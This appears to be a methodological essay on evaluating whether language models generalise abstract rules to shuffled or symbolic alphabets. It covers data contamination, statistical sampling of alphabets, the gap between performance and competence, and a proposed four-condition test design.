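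A model can also use fewer reasoning tokens when a condition is familiar. o1-preview was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, but the second letters took far more reasoning tokens. For a model as accurate as GPT-5.4, it would make sense to compare the number of reasoning tokens in published and fresh alphabets as well as the scores.

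McCoy and colleagues could only estimate how common each task was in GPT-4's training data, by counting examples in C4. This estimate was imperfect. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of forum posts and tutorials than C4 does.

A newer method tests for a model's preferences without needing a collection of text. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which small models receive random letters and must identify which of 26 possible shifts produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so a steady preference must come from the model. An evaluator could adapt this by asking which letter follows k in a "fictional alphabet" without showing the model one. If the model often answered w, its training data may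 have included Hodel and West's alphabet, where w follows k. A preference can have other causes, though, such as a general bias toward certain numbers or letters.

### New words that the model already knew

Researchers sometimes learn that a condition wasn't new only after others have reported results on it. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, examined COGS, a test in which a model turns sentences into logical formulas. The training examples include "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". The test then uses it as the object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A model that handles the new sentence has supposedly generalised a familiar word to a role in which that word never appeared during training.

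That holds for a model trained only on COGS, but not for T5, a Google model that had already trained on about a trillion tokens from C4, where the word "hedgehog" surely appears as a grammatical object. Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words with invented strings such as `bahufowu`, and searched C4 to confirm that the strings were absent. T5's score fell from 83% to between 64 and 69%. When they used newly added tokens instead, it fell to 32% at best. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated generalisation by 14 to 19 points based on the invented strings, and by about 51 based on the new tokens.

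A control in the same study complicates this conclusion. It tested the replaced words in new sentences that kept them in their training role. The next table gives T5's accuracy on those sentences and its accuracy when the words appear in new roles. Both figures exclude test questions that involve new sentence structures.

| Controlled words | Role from training | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97% | 96% |
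| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens with random embeddings | 79% | 37% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the old one. The strings seem to have been hard for it in any role, so the drop of 14 to 19 points may have little to do with the loss of earlier examples in the tested role. With new tokens, the new role was much harder. But adding a token after pretraining causes problems of its own, and a smaller T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on the new-token version, against 28% for the fully pretrained one.

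*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a similar contrast. Replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining, for which every word was equally new. Earlier exposure clearly affected the results, but it is unclear whether it helped by showing the models the words in the tested role or just by making the words easy to process. An alphabet test with rare symbols would have the same ambiguity.

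### Old puzzles in new spelling

Another approach is to disguise a puzzle that the model may already know. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Contestants receive a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the grammar, and translate some more. If the language is Welsh, a model that already knows Welsh can translate the sentences without working out the grammar from the examples.

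The researchers swapped the letters of each language to make up to six versions of each problem. They wrote the swapping rules by hand because random swaps could have ruined some problems. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, and the vowels go in pairs such as e and i. The new spelling had to keep each pair together, or the pattern would have been much harder to see. Anyone who disguises an alphabet puzzle also needs to preserve whatever the solution depends on.

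The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but no model scored above 0.48 on the respelled ones. Unfamiliar spelling can also be harder for people, so Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a respelled version. Those who saw a respelled version scored 5.7 percentage points lower. On the same six problems, reasoning models' scores fell by about as much, and the average model's score fell slightly more. This comparison suggests that lost knowledge doesn't explain the models' whole drop.

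Two further tests help show which kind of exposure mattered. In one, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, including translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In the other, they used five problems from the 2025 competition that weren't yet online. Scores dropped by a similar amount after respelling, even though no model could have memorised the answers. They infer that knowledge of the languages accounts for much of the gap.

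An evaluator could also remove information from alphabet problems, by posing new problems in Hodel and West's alphabet without showing the alphabet itself. A model that had not seen the alphabet in training should then do little better than guess the missing letter, so frequent correct answers would indicate that it had. Wrong answers would not show that the alphabet was absent from the training data, just as a failure to recite it would not.

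Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues developed Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The mystery version keeps the same rules but calls picking up a block "attack" and stacking it "overcome". These names were fixed and public, so a later model could have seen them in training, and the researchers made another version with random strings as names. In 2024 they reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of the mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings.

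The difference between the two disguised versions is far too large to be chance. The model may have seen the published words in training, or it may just keep track of random strings less well than words. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to compare the model's results on the published words with its results on a new list of equally misleading words.

### When developers train on puzzle generators

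Keeping the test items secret doesn't help if the model was trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind. Many developers now improve reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards the right answers. This takes many problems that a program can mark, and letter puzzles are easy to make and mark.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 programs that generate such problems. They write that this removes concerns about memorisation, since no two problems are identical. This addresses memorisation of the exact problems, but a model trained on the collection would still have seen their format many times.

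Two of its tasks resemble the alphabet tests. The first is decoding shift ciphers, with shifts from 1 to 25. A model trained on this task would practise shifts of both 2 and 13, which could remove the difference McCoy and colleagues found between them. The second is sorting words, but its settings change only the number and length of the words, so it gives no practice with an invented order.

The public test *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a task in which models sort words by an invented alphabetical order. Sometimes two letters are swapped, sometimes one or two are moved to the beginning or end, and sometimes the whole order is new. Some models understood the new order but still sorted by the usual one.

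In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) chose 35 kinds of puzzle for a training collection, drawing on that same test among other sources. If they included its sorting task with new orders, a model trained on the collection would have practised with many invented alphabets. They checked that none of their generated problems was identical to a test problem. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the collection scored 25.5% on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, compared with 17.5% for the standard version of the same model. Practice on related tasks can thus raise a score even when no questions are shared, although some of the gain may be a general improvement in reasoning.

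The practice can also come from a different task. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on algorithmic puzzles, and its accuracy on algebra problems rose from 24% to 53%. Other developers train models on generated puzzles before the broader language training, which *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes as an established approach.

This makes it much less safe to assume that GPT-5.4 and other commercial models haven't trained on invented alphabets than it was for GPT-3, though it doesn't show that any of them have. Testing with a new alphabet order wouldn't reveal such training, because a model trained on thousands of random alphabets would do equally well on the next one. The evaluator would need to change the format itself, for example by adding a rule that no public generator uses, and test it on people to find out how much harder it made the puzzle.

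### Keeping a condition new

The easiest precaution is to generate the alphabet at test time. A program can shuffle the symbols for every run and record the order, so that others can repeat the experiment exactly. Some random orders will contain familiar stretches, such as x y or part of a keyboard row, and the program can reject these. If the test compares models with people, both should get the same set of alphabets.

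Keeping a test set private keeps its items out of training data for longer, but it also hides mistakes from readers. The symbol list printed by Stevenson and colleagues contradicts three of the expected answers, and readers can see this only because both the list and the answers are public. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which could in principle train a later model on them. One compromise is to keep the alphabets private until the results are out, then publish them and draw new ones for the next test.

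Searching the training text works best when the text is open, as it was for T5. Even then, a search for `x y l k w b` would miss the same letters written without spaces, or separated by commas and quotation marks. It would also miss a program that produces the order by shuffling the alphabet with a fixed random seed, because the order appears only when someone runs the program.

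## What does a score in a new alphabet show about generalisation?

Researchers and press offices have concluded anything from "this model had trouble with this list" to "AI can't reason abstractly" from low scores in new alphabets. The table lists these conclusions from weakest to strongest. Each needs the evidence for all the conclusions above it, plus further evidence of its own.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
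|---|---|
| This model lost accuracy on this alphabet | The same rules in both alphabets, enough puzzles, and a list that agrees with the expected answers |
| It loses accuracy on unfamiliar alphabets | Results from several random alphabets |
| It depends on a familiar order | A test that changes the order but keeps the symbols |
| It lacks the abstract rule | Evidence that the supporting steps work, and that room to reason doesn't restore the score |
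| AI systems lack the abstract rule | Results from many current models, including those that reason before answering |

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (what a solver does on one occasion) from competence (the ability behind it). A score measures performance, but the last two claims are about competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a solver has an ability.

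### Comparing the drops

Even the weakest claim needs a comparison, because a new alphabet may make the puzzles harder for everyone. An evaluator can allow for this by subtracting the drop in people's scores from the drop in the model's:

`D = (M_Latin − M_symbols) − (P_Latin − P_symbols)`

M is the model's accuracy and P is people's. GPT-4o went from 0.85 to 0.48 and adults from 0.88 to 0.89, so

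`D = 0.37 − (−0.01) = 0.38`

D would be zero if the symbols had lowered GPT-4o's and the adults' scores by the same number of points. The standard deviations in Stevenson and colleagues' results suggest that D has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance variation among the people and runs can't explain a value of 0.38.

But D removes only the difficulties that people and models share. For example, the 10-token limit stopped the models from writing out their working, while people could still study the list. If this lowered the models' scores, the loss is still part of the 0.38.

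The solvers' starting levels also matter. The next table shows each model's drop from Latin to symbols, measured in three ways. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so 80% correct means odds of 4.

| Model | Points lost | Share of Latin score lost | Odds fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 52 | 66% | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 46 | 77% | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 44% | 6.1 |
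| Claude 3.5 | 22 | 32% | 2.5 |

Llama lost the most points, but Gemma lost the largest share of its score. Gemma started at 60%, so it couldn't have lost more than 60 points. There is no single correct measure, so an evaluator shouldn't rely much on a ranking that changes with the measure used.

Scores near the maximum can also hide a drop in performance. Adults solved nearly nine in ten puzzles in every alphabet. If the symbols made the puzzles harder, adults may have taken longer over each one without making more mistakes. Recording the time per puzzle would show whether they did.

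Two comparisons largely avoid these problems. Gemma and the children scored almost the same with the Latin alphabet (60% and 62%), but on symbols Gemma scored 14% and the children 67%. GPT-4o scored higher than the children with the Latin alphabet but lower on symbols. A different scale can change the size of a gap but not who is ahead, so this reversal doesn't depend on how one measures the drop.

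### One alphabet is a sample of one

Stevenson and colleagues tested 62 adults and ran each model about 55 times, but they used only one symbol list. Their statistics show that the result would probably hold for other people and other runs with that list, but not whether it would hold for other lists.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier author. Suppose people do a task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each, tests many people and finds that they do better with the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant and would probably recur with new participants, because one experimenter happened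 to pick easier nouns and the other easier verbs. To discover the mistake, they would need to test more words rather than more people.

Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4 was very sensitive to such choices. They gave it lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. When they replaced the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right in only 29.6%. The counting task was the same, but the score fell by almost 19 points, far more than the first score's usual margin of error of about 4 points either way. Rewording the question raised the mango score to 76.2%.

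Alphabets may vary just as much. If a model's accuracy differs between alphabets with a standard deviation of *s*, its average over *K* alphabets with *m* puzzles each has a standard error of roughly

`√( s²/K + p(1 − p)/(K × m) )`

where *p* is its average accuracy. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.10. With 600 puzzles in one alphabet, the standard error is about 10 points. With 40 puzzles in each of 15 alphabets, which is the same number of puzzles, it is about 3 points. An evaluator who ignores the differences between alphabets would report 2 points in both cases.

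A high score in one shuffled alphabet also doesn't show that a model would do well in others. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 99.17% on 600 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of about 98.1% to 99.6%. The interval accounts for how the score might vary with other puzzles in the same shuffled alphabet, but not with other alphabets. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish robustness to other orders.

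Lewis and Mitchell have better evidence on this point because they drew seven alphabets at each level of shuffling, but their simplest symbol problems used only two lists.

Clark proposed statistics that treat the words, as well as the people, as a sample. According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, he also pointed out that the conventional analysis would be correct if each person had a different, ideally random, sample of items. In an alphabet test, a program could draw a new alphabet for each participant and give the same set of alphabets to the models. Each model would then solve puzzles in many alphabets, so the analysis of its scores should treat alphabets as a sample too. *The generalizability crisis* argues that few psychologists treat their materials as a sample, even when they clearly mean to generalise beyond them.

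Results from one list are enough to refute a universal claim. The four models' low scores show that those models could not apply simple rules in every alphabet when answering immediately, and GPT-5.4's score shows that at least one language model can work with an unfamiliar order.

### Do the drops show missing abstraction?

The case that a model lacks an abstract rule is strongest when it seems able to do the supporting steps but still fails the problem. In Stevenson and colleagues' tests, Claude could double symbols in the new alphabet and name a symbol's neighbours when asked, but it solved fewer than half of the symbol analogies. Arguably, having an abstract idea of "next" means being able to apply it to any list. A model that can apply it only to lists from its training data would have many separate facts about what follows what, but no general rule. Bad luck with one list is also unlikely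 to explain the whole pattern, because Lewis and Mitchell's three models did worse in many different alphabets, while people's accuracy on the simplest problems hardly changed.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability. They call this mistake "auxiliary oversight" and describe three other possible causes of failure. The task may make extra demands, the model may have too little computation before it answers, or another process it has learned may interfere. All three are plausible here. The puzzles required counting, Stevenson and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing, and knowing the usual order of the alphabet can interfere with using a shuffled one.

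Millière and Rathkopf grant that people also have to track how many places to move. But people can look back at the printed alphabet, so tracking this may be much easier for them.

The strongest evidence that GPT-4 had some idea of the rule is Webb and colleagues' finding that it did about as well as people once it could run code. A model with no idea of the rule couldn't have decided what to count or how to use the result.

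Claude's higher score with sorted symbols also suggests that its rule didn't depend on letters. If that gain is real, Claude could treat punctuation as an alphabet, but needed an order that it probably already knew.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as abstraction. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the drops that Lewis and Mitchell found to problems with retrieval (recalling a relevant case), abstraction, and re-representation (redescribing a problem so that it matches that case). If GPT-4 needed code to redescribe letters as numbers, it could have understood the relation but struggled with re-representation when it had no code.

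There is fairly good evidence that the 2024 models depended on familiar orders when they had to answer immediately. The evidence that they lacked the abstract rule is much weaker, because their scores rose when they could reason before answering and had numbers printed beside the symbols.

Scoring each letter separately would also help. When Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B predecessor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, with two solved examples, it got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time. Marking whole answers right or wrong would hide that the model left the correct letter unchanged. The result also shows that a small model can have trouble with predecessors even in a familiar alphabet.

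### What does a high score show?

A high score may come from an abstract rule, from practice with the puzzle format, or from a different rule that happens to give the same answers. In `a b → a c`, for example, the new letter is one place after b and two places after a. A solver who thinks the rule is "make the last letter the one two places after the first" will still correctly answer `g i` for `g h`. An evaluator could tell the two rules apart with `g k`, where replacing the last letter with its successor gives `g l` and the other rule gives `g i`.

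Models sometimes find unintended rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers from 0 to 9 and had to give both their rule and their answer.

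In one puzzle, which used numbers as arbitrary labels for colours, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but relabelling the colours could have changed the result. Symbols in an alphabet test also have numbers, their character codes, which a model could exploit in the same way if the evaluator sorted the list.

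OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it saw them as text and could use code. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The 7% figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People might also have used more shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of pictures.

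When the models received the puzzles as pictures, accuracy underestimated how often they found the rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so it had often found the rule but couldn't apply it. An alphabet test could detect the same problem by asking for the rule as well as the answer. A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer, but the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

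A model's method can differ from people's without being a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's ability just because it works differently from a person's. In their example, a model that has memorised a table of sums can't add, but one that has learned a general procedure can, even if no person would use that procedure. Turning letters into numbers is a general procedure, since it works for any list. An evaluator should test whether a method still works with new alphabets, longer lists and larger steps, rather than whether it resembles a child's.

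Consistency is another useful check. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new grid puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had the same independent 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The models may have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. An evaluator could likewise pose one letter-string rule in ten alphabets and count how often a model gets all ten right.

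Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations were similar for puzzles with similar operations, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles' rules differed considerably. Models can evidently represent an operation fairly generally and still apply it unreliably.

### Testing the public claims

The strongest claim in the table at the start of this section comes from the University of Amsterdam's press release of December 2025. It quotes Claire Stevenson as saying that "AI models lack this abstract insight", meaning the insight that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and describes the difference between human and artificial reasoning as "fundamental". The evidence was four models' scores on one symbol list. The paper's conclusions are narrower, mostly limited to "the LLMs we tested". GPT-5.4's results contradict the press release's general claim,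 at least for shuffled letters.

According to the release, children "even performed better" with the symbols. They scored 5 points higher than with the Latin alphabet, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Stevenson and colleagues end their paper by asking whether generalising to unfamiliar domains is what separates human from artificial general intelligence. The question is a little odd, because artificial general intelligence usually means a system with the full range of human abilities, including this one. It makes more sense to ask whether this ability is what current systems lack. To test that, Stevenson and colleagues rightly propose far-transfer tasks on which the models haven't trained. But one kind of puzzle couldn't answer the question, because people also did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's harder symbol problems despite having general intelligence.

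Melanie Mitchell, who worked on both of those studies and on Beger and colleagues', made a more limited claim in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). She agreed that training models to reason before answering improves their accuracy, but cautioned that the text they write while reasoning may not reflect what happens inside them and is partly unnecessary. She said people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. She compared them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which seems to work although nobody knows exactly what associations it uses.

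This claim, that a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it, is easier to defend because it leaves open whether models can generalise. o3's unintended rules are good evidence for it, but they don't show how often newer models use shortcuts. Her point about reasoning text is also a reason for some caution about the stated rules in her own study, though those were part of the models' answers rather than their reasoning.

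Other researchers Quanta interviewed disagreed about what reasoning models do. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks they use "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that one well-known failure, reported by researchers at Apple in 2025, came from a quirk of training that doesn't affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. Everyone interviewed accepted that negative findings may not apply to the newest models. The alphabet scores from 2024 may not apply to those models either.

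### A test that separates symbols from order

Stevenson and colleagues' symbol list changed both the symbols and their order. An evaluator could separate these two changes with four conditions, each using a list of 12 members. The prompt can give new symbols a familiar order by including a key that matches each symbol to a letter.

| | Usual letter order | New letter order |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | `a b c d e f g h i j k l` | `f c k a h l d i b g e j` |
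| Symbols | `~ % + @ ! & $ * / ^ # {`, where `~` is a, `%` is b, `+` is c, and so on | `~ % + @ ! & $ * / ^ # {`, where `~` is f, `%` is c, `+` is k, and so on |

The same rule then gives these puzzles:

| | Usual letter order | New letter order |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | `a b → a c`, so `e h → e i` | `f c → f k`, so `h i → h b` |
| Symbols | `~ % → ~ +`, so `! * → ! /` | `~ % → ~ +`, so `! * → ! /` |

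The two symbol puzzles differ only in their key. In the usual order, a solver can translate `*` into h, think of i and translate back to `/`. In the new order, translating into letters doesn't help, so the solver has to use the list. The letter conditions should also have a key, with each letter mapped to itself, so that all four prompts have the same layout.

The question also has a gap between its two members, so the possible rules give different answers. In the first puzzle, a literal rule gives `e c`, and the rule "two places after the first letter" gives `e g`.

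Fifteen alphabets per condition would be reasonable, because the Latin alphabet contains 15 stretches of 12 letters, from a–l to o–z. A program would draw new symbol lists and shuffled orders to match. Each model would solve 40 puzzles per alphabet, once answering immediately and once with room to reason. Each person would solve a few puzzles in every condition, with randomly chosen alphabets and the conditions in random order. Some extra puzzles should only require doubling a symbol, to test whether the solver can read and write the symbols when their order doesn't matter.

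The next table gives invented scores, in percent, for puzzles that depend on order. In this example, people score about 90 in all four conditions.

| Letters, usual order | Letters, new order | Symbols, usual order | Symbols, new order | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | The model can apply the rule to new symbols and new orders |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | New symbols cause the difficulty |
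| 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | The model depends on a familiar order |
| 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 | The usual alphabetical order interferes when the letters are shuffled |
| 90 | 85 | 85 | 40 | The model can handle either change, but not both together |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nothing about transfer, because the puzzles are too hard even in the ordinary alphabet |

If new symbols cause the difficulty, the doubling puzzles help to explain why. A model that can't double the symbols probably has trouble reading or writing them. If it can double them, it may have trouble using the key or treating the symbols as an alphabet.

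If people's scores fell in the same pattern as the model's, the difficulty would probably lie in the puzzles.

If the model seems to depend on a familiar order, the evaluator should repeat the test with a number beside each member of the list. If the score returned to 90, that would mean the model knew the rule but had trouble finding positions in the list or counting. If the score stayed near 50 even with the numbers and room to reason, the most likely explanation would be that the model lacked the abstract rule.
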